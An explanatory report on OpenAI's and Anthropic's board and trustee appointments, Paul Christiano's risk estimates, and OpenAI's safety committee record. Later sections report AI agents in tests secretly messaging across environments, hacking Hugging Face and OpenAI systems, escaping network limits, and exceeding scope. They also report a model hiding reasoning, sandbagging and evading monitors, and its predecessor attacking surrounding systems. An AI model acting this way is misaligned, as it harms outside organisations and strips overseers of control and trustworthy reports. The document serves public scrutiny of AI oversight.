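Summers resigned on 19 November 2025, after released emails showed that he had stayed in friendly contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein long after Epstein's 2008 conviction. He also gave up several other posts, including the chair of the Center for Global Development, and Fortune reported that the New York Times would not renew his contract as a contributor. The resignation was unrelated to OpenAI's work, but it shows one risk of choosing a director for his public standing, which he can lose within a week.

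David Vélez and Robin Vince joined OpenAI's board in July 2026. According to *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the announcement, Vélez founded Nubank in 2013 and built it into Latin America's largest digital bank, with more than 135 million customers. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs before taking over BNY in 2022. Taylor said they had used technology to reshape financial services and would help OpenAI serve more businesses and people around the world. OpenAI also mentioned their experience running charities, which is relevant to the Foundation's grants.

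Dina linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. The two men suit a company preparing to sell shares, and Vince spoke of the need for strong governance and responsible deployment. OpenAI announced the appointments on 21 July, the same day it disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. It must have chosen the two men before then, so the appointments were not a response to the attack. Nearly nine months after the restructuring, Kolter was still the only AI safety researcher on either board.

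Not For Private Gain objected that both men run companies that buy OpenAI's products, and pointed out that neither would serve only the nonprofit. OpenAI's next appointment addressed the lack of a nonprofit-only director.

### Paul Christiano's seat

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He had worked at OpenAI for years and been head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose model-testing team later became METR. METR is one of the four organisations that signed agreements in November to place evaluators at OpenAI, so Christiano may help oversee the company's response to findings from a group that began at his own nonprofit.

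Some press accounts overstate his role. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduced him simply as a member of OpenAI's board, but he votes only on the Foundation's board.

The Foundation credited Christiano with disagreeing with companies like OpenAI, whereas OpenAI had credited earlier directors Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince with building businesses. Taylor praised Christiano's technical judgement and his focus on the hardest questions about capable systems. The Foundation added that he had been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and that it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It also accepted that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks.

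A company can welcome a critic to its board and still object to the criticism, as Toner found when Altman complained about her paper in 2023.

### His job in government

Christiano still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. CAISI succeeded the institute where he ran AI safety. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in his CAISI role from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations.

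The second half of this commitment covers every developer's models. Without it, a director of OpenAI could help the government test a model from Google or Anthropic, learn confidential details about a competitor and influence the government's conclusions. But CAISI loses his help with the evaluations he used to work on, including those of capabilities that matter for national security, and few people have comparable experience.

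Under the footnote's terms, Christiano might still advise on general standards for AI testing, which would affect OpenAI along with other developers, unless he counts them as matters related to OpenAI. The commitment applies only to his government work, and the Foundation did not say whether he would stand aside at OpenAI when the SSC discusses the company's dealings with CAISI.

His government job did mean that the SSC gained someone who had seen how officials examine models from several companies.

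### What he thinks the risk is

In a statement published on the day of his appointment, Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He described two causes of this risk. First, AI systems may soon automate AI research, with each improvement producing more and better automated researchers to make the next one. He thought this might yield more algorithmic progress in six months than the field had made in nearly a decade. Second, companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to deceive people or seek power if that earns more reward.

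He expected that if developers built superintelligent systems without better alignment, people would permanently lose control of them and most people could die. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, taking into account everything he knew, including the chance that companies or governments would act in time. He cautioned that the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model.

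The two numbers imply that he expected the danger to grow. If the risk is 4% in the first year and 15% over all three years, then the risk over the second and third years, given that nothing went wrong in the first, is (0.15 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 11.5%, which is roughly 6% a year.

In November, Christiano gave higher figures in Toronto lectures hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and then in the interview with Patel. Wilkins (2026) reported the figures from the lectures in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*.

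| When | What he estimated | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November, Toronto | Misaligned AI stops people going about life normally within a year | None stated | About 20% |
| November, Toronto | AI takeover | Developers build as fast as they can | About 50% |
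| 16 November, podcast | AI takeover within a year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November, podcast | Superintelligence within a year | Developers do not slow down | About one in three |

These estimates cover different things. The 20% includes collateral damage that falls short of a takeover, and the coin flip applies only if developers take the fastest route. Wilkins opened his article by suggesting that a coin toss might be the best odds available, which presents Christiano's estimate for reckless development as an estimate for the world as it is.

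The comparison between 4% and "nearer 10% than 1%" is closer, although 4% is itself proportionally nearer 10% than 1%. Even so, his estimate had probably risen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the board member cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

He worries most about a process that takes place while a company is developing its models, when the SSC's authority is less clear than over releases.

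### The resignation from Constellation

One safety researcher with past ties to OpenAI protested against Christiano's appointment by giving up membership of Constellation, a centre in Berkeley, California, where many AI risk researchers work. The same critic had written that affiliation with OpenAI led researchers to behave with low integrity.

The argument behind the resignation was that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety movement over the past decade, and that the movement could not reliably do good until it understood how that happened. The critic thought recovery would start with a willingness to describe the companies honestly, and that Christiano had in effect committed himself not to do so by joining OpenAI's board. Christiano had also shaped Constellation's strategy more than anyone else, so the critic expected the same reticence to spread there.

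The argument applies even if Christiano is honest. A director has a duty of confidentiality, works closely with the executives he oversees and may think that a public complaint would reduce his influence in private. Nearly anyone in Christiano's place would have these reasons to say less.

Several other readers thought he had softened the tone of his statement because he was now a director. One found this strange because the statement came within weeks of front-page reports about AI agents committing crimes, and because he had built his reputation partly by writing about AI risk without alarming people. Another thought the statement was stark by his past standards. Both could be right if his language had become more alarming, but not as quickly as his views had.

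His defenders replied that OpenAI was not silencing someone who had been speaking freely, since he had largely stopped commenting on research forums when he went to work for the government. One defender thought it reasonable for some careful people to join powerful institutions and argue with them from inside, while others stay independent and speak in public. The quick reply was that it is odd for anyone to have to choose. The defender's argument also concedes the critic's main point, that a board seat quietens people, and claims that the influence makes up for it.

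Others trusted Christiano personally. A commenter who considered any technical job at OpenAI unethical still thought this role defensible, because they expected Christiano to resign and explain why if the board proved useless.

### The agreement he signed when he left

That trust was tested when someone asked whether Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement on leaving OpenAI in 2021. In May 2024 the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, often worth far more than their salaries. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from the promise.

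The question mattered because an expert director's value to the public depends partly on whether he would speak out. If Christiano had signed such an agreement and never mentioned it, even after the practice became a scandal, he might also keep quiet about more serious problems.

Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement and had not discussed it publicly, and he gave a timeline explaining how this had come about. He disagreed with one commenter's reading of the agreement's legal and practical meaning. He also said that he held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and holds none now. The person who had raised concerns about his willingness to blow the whistle found the full reply reasonable.

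The most useful part of the answer is that he holds no shares. OpenAI cannot threaten to take away his equity, and a higher share price does not make him richer. On this point he is freer than many of the company's former staff. But he could have disclosed the agreement in 2024, when other former employees were disclosing theirs at some risk to themselves. He did so only two years later, after a stranger asked.

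### Two months on the board

Christiano has criticised AI developers publicly since September, which is some evidence that a seat does not quieten a critic. In the interview that Patel published on 16 November, he said developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because a rival state could otherwise steal a company's methods and race ahead if the company later slowed down for safety. He also said that the companies' risk assessment and governance (which at OpenAI includes the committee he sits on) were probably not mature enough to notice when things were going wrong and respond properly.

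According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, reaching Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people agree with him about a pause.

OpenAI earns its money by releasing better models, and a company that wanted a quiet director would not have welcomed Christiano's interview. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz urged readers to listen to all of it and observed that, apart from the timing, Christiano described much the same world he might have described in 2016. If so, joining the board has not changed his opinions.

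He stressed, however, that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say where anyone at either company stood. Nearly all his criticism was of the whole industry, or of OpenAI and Anthropic together. In his September statement, he had also said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

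So the appointment does not seem to have discouraged Christiano from warning people about AI, but it may have made him less willing to say what OpenAI is doing wrong, which he now knows more about than almost any outsider. Two months is a short time, though, and nobody can know what he would have told Patel if he had not joined the board.

Kolter has been quieter. When Christiano joined, Kolter, the SSC's chair, had made no public comment on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when asked for his views, according to InternetUA's translation of a TechCrunch report. His committee was overseeing the investigation, which is a legitimate reason to say nothing while it was under way. Serving directors can still speak publicly, though, as Toner did when she published her criticism.

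Unlike the Constellation critic, Wilkins had no complaint about Christiano's candour, but he asked why anyone who believed these warnings would stay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned the day before Christiano's appointment to warn the public about the same danger. Christiano answered that developers can do a lot to reduce the risk on their own, by slowing down, sharing evidence and agreeing standards, and that OpenAI could make a significant difference if it rose to the occasion. Whether that justifies staying depends on how much one vote on the SSC can change, and Christiano would have to reconsider if the committee's recommendations had no effect.

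The public might not learn much if he did leave. Listed companies must describe a departing director's disagreements, but that rule would not cover him even if OpenAI went public. It would apply to the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, where he is only an observer. He would have to explain his reasons voluntarily, within his duty of confidentiality.

### The appointments against the demands

No government or other outside body chose any of these directors, so none meets the demand for public seats, whatever their earlier careers. The table lists only directors' ties known from public sources, which do not show private investments or the size of any payments to OpenAI.

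| Director and date of appointment | Technical safety expertise | Independence | Exclusion of the chief executive, public seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, November 2023 | None; software engineer and executive | Runs Sierra, which builds on OpenAI's models | No bearing |
| Larry Summers, November 2023 (left November 2025) | None | Never an OpenAI employee; many outside posts | Former Treasury secretary, not a government appointee |
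| Sam Altman, returned March 2024 | None as a researcher | Chief executive | Votes on both boards; on the safety committee until September 2024 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, March 2024 | Medicine and drug development | No known business tie | Former head of a charity, not a public appointee |
| Nicole Seligman, March 2024 | None; lawyer | No known business tie | No bearing |
| Fidji Simo, March 2024 (left 2025) | None | Became an OpenAI executive | No bearing |
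| Paul Nakasone, June 2024 | Security | No known business tie | Former NSA director, not a government appointee |
| Zico Kolter, August 2024 | Machine learning and robustness | Advised AI companies when appointed; not on the PBC's board | Chairs the safety committee, without Altman as a member |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi, January 2025 | None | His firm invests in AI data centres | No bearing |
| David Vélez, July 2026 | None | Runs a customer, Nubank | No bearing |
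| Robin Vince, July 2026 | Financial risk management | Runs a customer, BNY | No bearing |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Alignment research and model testing | Former employee without shares; not on the PBC's board | Government adviser, but the Foundation chose him |

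## Anthropic's directors and trustees and how they were received

Paul Christiano became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust three years before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trust has had nine trustees and elected four directors, and Christiano is the only one of those 13 people who had done technical research on AI safety.

### How the trust chooses directors

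Anthropic's board picked the original five trustees after a year-long search, and serving trustees have chosen every new trustee since. The trustees use the trust's special Class T share to elect directors to the company's board.

Anthropic's trustees must consult the company's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about new trustees and consider their views, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). Morley, Berger and Simmerman are lawyers who helped design the trust. The trustees can ignore the advice, but Amodei still gets to comment on the people who will choose most of the board that supervises him.

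Trustees serve one-year terms, which the lawyers describe as a way to make them answer to their peers. The short terms also let a majority decline to renew a trustee who keeps disagreeing with them.

The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information. According to loops, the company must also warn the trust before taking certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

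If the trustees neglect their purpose, the company can go to court to enforce the trust, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The lawyers mention no similar right for the public, although the trust exists partly to protect people outside the company.

In October 2026 loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and suspected that the voting agreement might restrict whom the trust could appoint. The IPO filings did reveal that a committee of Anthropic's board can block the trust's choice for one of the four board seats the trust fills.

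### The directors it has elected

The trust was slow to use its power to elect directors. Under Anthropic's original 2021 plan, a forerunner of the trust would have begun electing them in 2023. In October 2023 Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust could elect one of the company's five directors, and that this would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust announced its first choice, Jay Kreps, on 29 May 2024.

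Shortly before that, the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not said how large, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. The post's author welcomed Kreps's election but asked whether it was on schedule, and was about 75% confident that it was late and that Anthropic had announced it then to limit the damage from the post. The election was late by the 2021 plan, but the redesigned trust may have had a different timetable.

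Kreps ran Confluent, a company that makes software for moving data between computer systems. As he joined, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, left the board to concentrate on his other work, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Muehlhauser had led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first groups to study the dangers of advanced AI. The trust had not elected Muehlhauser, but he was the outside board member who knew most about AI risk, and he left as the trust's first director joined.

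A year later the trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. According to Anthropic, the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, cited Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College, where he studied, for work on AI and society. As a former Facebook director, he also had experience serving under a founder who controls the votes.

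Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term. In the announcement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his record in technology, public service and governance. The announcement did not mention that the trust had chosen him. Loops worked that out by elimination, and Anthropic's later count confirms it.

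Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board on 14 April. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now held a majority, which is true only if Liddell is one of the four. Daniela Amodei pointed out that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control*, called his appointment the tipping point.

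Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it met that deadline about a year early. The trust may have been entitled to elect a majority sooner, because its powers also grew when the company reached funding targets, which the 2023 announcement did not specify.

The trust's majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trust then had three of the six serving directors, and it had not replaced him by 7 October. Loops urged the trustees to fill the seat, partly because Amodei could break a tied vote while it was empty.

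The trust was short of members throughout. Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson were the only remaining trustees when the trust announced Kreps and Hastings as directors. When it announced Liddell and Narasimhan, the trustees were Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

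The trust had only three of its five trustees when it announced each of the four directors. If it elects directors by simple majority, two trustees could have decided each election. Christiano had left the month before the first announcement. He may have taken part in early discussions about Kreps, but the trust had no AI safety researcher among its trustees when it announced any of the directors.

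### From safety advocates to public figures

The first group had close ties to AI safety and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and treats advanced AI as one of the largest risks to humanity. Christiano was an alignment researcher. Robinson was running Effective Ventures US, which housed several of the movement's organisations, and later led the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bahl ran the global health charity Evidence Action. Shah, the only member of the group who remains, had worked at GiveWell, which recommends charities to the movement's donors.

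Later trustees came from government, law and academia. Fontaine, who joined in June 2025, leads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Anthropic explained that AI increasingly affects national security, and Amodei added that democracies need to keep the lead in developing AI responsibly. A trustee who shared this widely held view might be less willing to support a delay that helped China catch up.

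Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, replaced Bahl and Robinson in January 2026. He had helped lead a state working group on governing the most advanced AI models. Shah said the trust needed people who understood competition between countries. According to Anthropic (2026), Bahl and Robinson both praised the company's leaders as they left, and Robinson was impressed by how well its commitment to safety had lasted. Their praise is weak evidence, because it appeared in the company's own announcement, but neither has publicly complained about the trust since.

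In August Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn. He had been a trustee for about seven months, during which the trust elected two directors. Nothing suggests that he favoured the company, but the ban on trustees holding equity does not stop them from taking a well-paid job there later. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Anthropic does not appear to have a rule for trustees like the five-year ban in Senator Sanders's bill.

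Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined Anthropic's trust on 9 July. According to Anthropic, Daniela Amodei said he would help the company anticipate how AI will affect workers and economies. He will also advise its economic researchers. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, described him as a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still question.

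Bernanke is a good choice if the main danger is mass unemployment or a financial panic. His career is less relevant to the possibility that a model deceives its testers. But he has seen how regulators miss risks that build up across an industry, and he had to act in a crisis before anybody fully understood it, which few AI safety researchers have done.

Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, became a trustee on 21 October. He was on one of the teams that discovered the universe's accelerating expansion, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Daniela Amodei praised his willingness to follow evidence against the prevailing view in his field. He has written about how to reproduce research done with AI models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Of the four serving trustees, he is probably the best equipped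 to question a technical report on a model.

Safety advocates have published more about the trust's powers than about its trustees. A week after Stubbs joined, Mowshowitz questioned the trust's value for AI safety, judging it as a whole rather than any one trustee.

### How many have a technical safety background

The number of Anthropic directors and trustees with safety expertise depends on the criterion. The strict criterion used here includes only people who, before joining, had personally done technical research on making AI systems safe or on testing them for dangerous abilities. A looser one also includes people who had personally worked on policy towards the dangers of advanced AI. Neither counts running an organisation that employs such people.

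| Person | Role | Main background | Technical safety research | Policy work on AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trustee since 2023, chair | Global health | No | No |
| Paul Christiano | Trustee, 2023–24 | Alignment research | Yes | Yes |
| Jason Matheny | Trustee, 2023 | Security policy and research funding | No | Yes |
| Kanika Bahl | Trustee, 2023–26 | Global health | No | No |
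| Zach Robinson | Trustee, 2023–26 | Running effective altruism organisations | No | No |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee since 2025 | National security | No | No |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee, January–August 2026 | Law | No | Yes |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee since July 2026 | Economics | No | No |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee since October 2026 | Physics | No | No |
| Jay Kreps | Director, 2024–26 | Software | No | No |
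| Reed Hastings | Director since 2025 | Technology and entertainment | No | No |
| Chris Liddell | Director since February 2026 | Finance and government | No | No |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director since April 2026 | Medicine and drug development | No | No |

Of the 13 directors and trustees, one meets the strict criterion and three meet the looser one, but all three have left. None of the four trustees serving at the IPO or the three trust-elected directors meets either criterion. Fontaine is the most debatable case, because his think tank studies the risks of military AI.

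Anthropic's defenders can reply that trustees choose directors and advise management rather than evaluate models, and that experience of running institutions may be more useful for that work. Anthropic's leadership also has plenty of technical expertise. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on preventing accidents in AI systems and led research at OpenAI before co-founding the company. Boards need outsiders mostly for independence, which a CEO can't provide.

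But the trustees' job has become more technical. Since April 2026 they have had to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, and it is hard to choose a good reviewer of alignment tests without knowing the field. Neither member of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan or Liddell, is an AI specialist, although Narasimhan has managed the risks of new medicines.

OpenAI has the opposite problem. Its safety committee includes two AI safety researchers, but the board that chose them includes the chief executive.

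The trust may have trouble recruiting a safety researcher. Trustees cannot hold Anthropic shares, which rules out current staff and any former employees who want to keep theirs. The two early trustees who knew most about AI risk left because of their policy or government work, and other people qualified to be trustees are likely to get offers that conflict with the role. The ban on owning shares does not apply to directors, so these difficulties do not explain why the trust has never elected an AI safety researcher to the board.

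### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, above the offer price of $83. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The reports about special founder shares were accurate. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote their controlling share on ordinary matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the IPO before losing a say. The remaining 2% would be worth roughly $400 million at the offer price, so the founders would still have a lot at stake, but their control no longer depends on owning much of the company.

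Outside investors lost the most influence. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its newer investors so that the board would hear their views directly, but the new rules abolished it. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and neither can now elect a director even with the support of all the other outside shareholders.

This makes the trust's seats more important. Before the IPO, the investors' director could side with the trust's directors against the founders. Now the trust elects the only directors who do not owe their seats to the founders, so each vacancy among them removes a larger part of the board's independence.

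The listing also changed who could dissolve the trust. The concern in the LessWrong post was about shareholders as a whole, who in 2023 were mainly investors. Dissolving the trust now requires the consent of all seven founders, so Amazon and Google could not do it even with every other outside shareholder. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would need employees' help to overrule the trust. Employees are getting Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters, according to Financial Express.

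Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trustees choose their own successors, so the people who join now may influence the company for many years. If no trustee understands technical AI safety, they may find it harder to recognise a candidate who does.

Owning shares also gives the trust's directors a personal interest in the company's share price, which trustees do not have. Hastings holds 9,410 restricted share units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the IPO, according to Financial Express. Liddell proposed to buy $3 million worth. Money in the charitable fund cannot enrich Hastings, and $780,000 is a small sum for a billionaire. But if the fund bought the full $300 million, a delayed model could cost it tens of millions of dollars on paper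 in a day.

The company's bills are a stronger source of pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the IPO, almost twice the first year's bills, so a director could vote to delay a model for a few months without putting the company in immediate danger. Paying the rest depends on years of rapid revenue growth, which a long pause would threaten.

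On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, who had read the October prospectus, thought it played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also noted that Anthropic would not slow the general pace of AI development unless the rest of the industry did. That position is compatible with Amodei's promise, since a company can hold back a model it thinks unsafe while still racing to build the next one. If the promise is tested, the trust's directors will be the only board members whom Amodei and his co-founders did not choose.

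The public will learn more about those directors than about the trustees who elect them. The rule that makes listed companies disclose a departing director's disagreements does not cover trustees, so if Stubbs or Bernanke left the trust in protest, Anthropic could announce only that his term had ended.

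## What OpenAI's safety committee has delayed, approved and missed

New board members matter to the public if they change what a company does. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the best place to look for such a change because it comes close to what campaigners have asked for. It has expert members, excludes Sam Altman and can halt a release, though no public body chose any of its members. Paul Christiano joined six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so most of the decisions below date from when the chair, Zico Kolter, was the committee's only AI safety researcher.

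### Two formal delays

The best public evidence is a few lines of testimony that Kolter gave on 12 May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", he said, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that the committee had met no pushback, and that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model.

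Kolter testified under oath, and Not For Private Gain, which has no reason to flatter OpenAI, rated the company compliant with the clause on halting releases based on his testimony. But the campaigners lack details of when and why the committee used its power. OpenAI released well over a dozen models between September 2024 and the trial, and only one delay from that period is public. In July 2025, Altman said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests on a model whose weights anyone could download. The company released the model that August. He presented the delay as the company's decision, and no public evidence connects it to the committee.

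The lack of pushback against the two delays is hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee's judgement, but they may also have thought a short delay would do little harm, or have already decided to wait. The committee may also ask for delays only when it expects managers to agree. Outsiders would learn more from a case in which the committee held up an important launch against executives' wishes, but nobody has described one.

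The informal delays may be the better evidence of oversight, because they suggest that the committee did not simply accept the first summary it received. Campaigners hoped an expert chair would bring this kind of scrutiny. Kolter did not say whether the extra data ever led OpenAI to change a model or its safeguards.

### The weeks before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI researchers later found that AI agents in supposedly separate test environments had been exchanging messages since 12 May, the day Kolter testified. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later. Drawing on OpenAI's technical report, Not For Private Gain identifies several points at which somebody could have stopped the tests.

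On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack began that weekend and involved more than 17,000 actions. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's software for checking its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

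If someone had told the committee about the responders' advice on 27 June, it would have had two weeks to ask for the tests to stop. Not For Private Gain does not know whether anyone did. If nobody told the committee, OpenAI needs a rule about which incidents must reach it. If the committee knew but did not see what the messages meant, it needs more staff or more expertise. If it understood the danger but doubted that its powers covered a test, its contract with OpenAI needs clearer wording. Kolter's research would have made him a good person to ask about isolated agents that had found a way to talk to each other.

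OpenAI has publicly given the committee only one role in these events, saying afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", despite assuring the public that it kept such tests under constant oversight. The attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

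OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is partly right, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain counters that OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious, because the agents exploited unknown flaws in the company's test environment and worked together on a large scale.

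### The release of GPT-6 Astra

After the attack OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back larger training runs until it had set stricter security requirements, and restarted the largest on 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes all these decisions to the company. It concludes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" without naming the people who made that judgement. Neither this post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mentions the committee.

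Whoever made the decision had evidence on both sides. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems when they could not solve a task. Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none, though a careful director would want to know how many tests Astra's result was based on.

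OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI says these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But good test results are less reassuring when a model is better at concealing its reasoning. Safety committees exist to judge such trade-offs, but outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's committee considered this one.

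OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level, though OpenAI had said it would add them before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI released the plan for Astra's safeguards without having added them to the framework, and was improvising protections that should have been ready in advance. The SSC has had authority to approve the framework for model launches since 2024. There is no public record of it insisting on new rules before Astra's release or agreeing that the improvised safeguards were good enough.

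In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law by launching GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied the claim. The committee's view of that launch is not public either.

### The models OpenAI held back

OpenAI paused training again in September, this time for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. On 28 September it confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said a model trained to stay within its limits may also give up too easily on difficult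 tasks.

This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a release for safety reasons, and an executive, not a director, explained the decision. The committee may still have influenced it. Staff who expect Kolter and Christiano to examine a model have a reason to hold it back themselves, so the committee would never have to object. A committee with few recorded interventions could therefore be very effective or have no effect.

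| Events at OpenAI | What the company did | The committee's documented part |
|---|---|---|
| Model launches before May 2026 | Released some models later than planned | Two formal requests for a delay; other delays while it waited for data |
| Agents communicate between test environments, May–July 2026 | Patched a server and resumed tests | None |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Published a technical report in August | OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation |
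| Training pause after the attack | Restarted its largest run on 28 August | None |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Judged the safeguards sufficient | None |
| Second training pause, September | Stopped work on its most capable models | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Held the model back | None |

"None" here means that no public account describes a role for the committee, which may have acted in private.

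OpenAI's latest description of its process still leaves the committee's role unclear. Since the attack, the company has required a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. That discretion is reasonable for the many small decisions that part-time directors could not follow, but OpenAI did not list any decisions that must go to the committee. This is much weaker than the approval right in the 2025 agreement with California.

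### Part-time members without known staff

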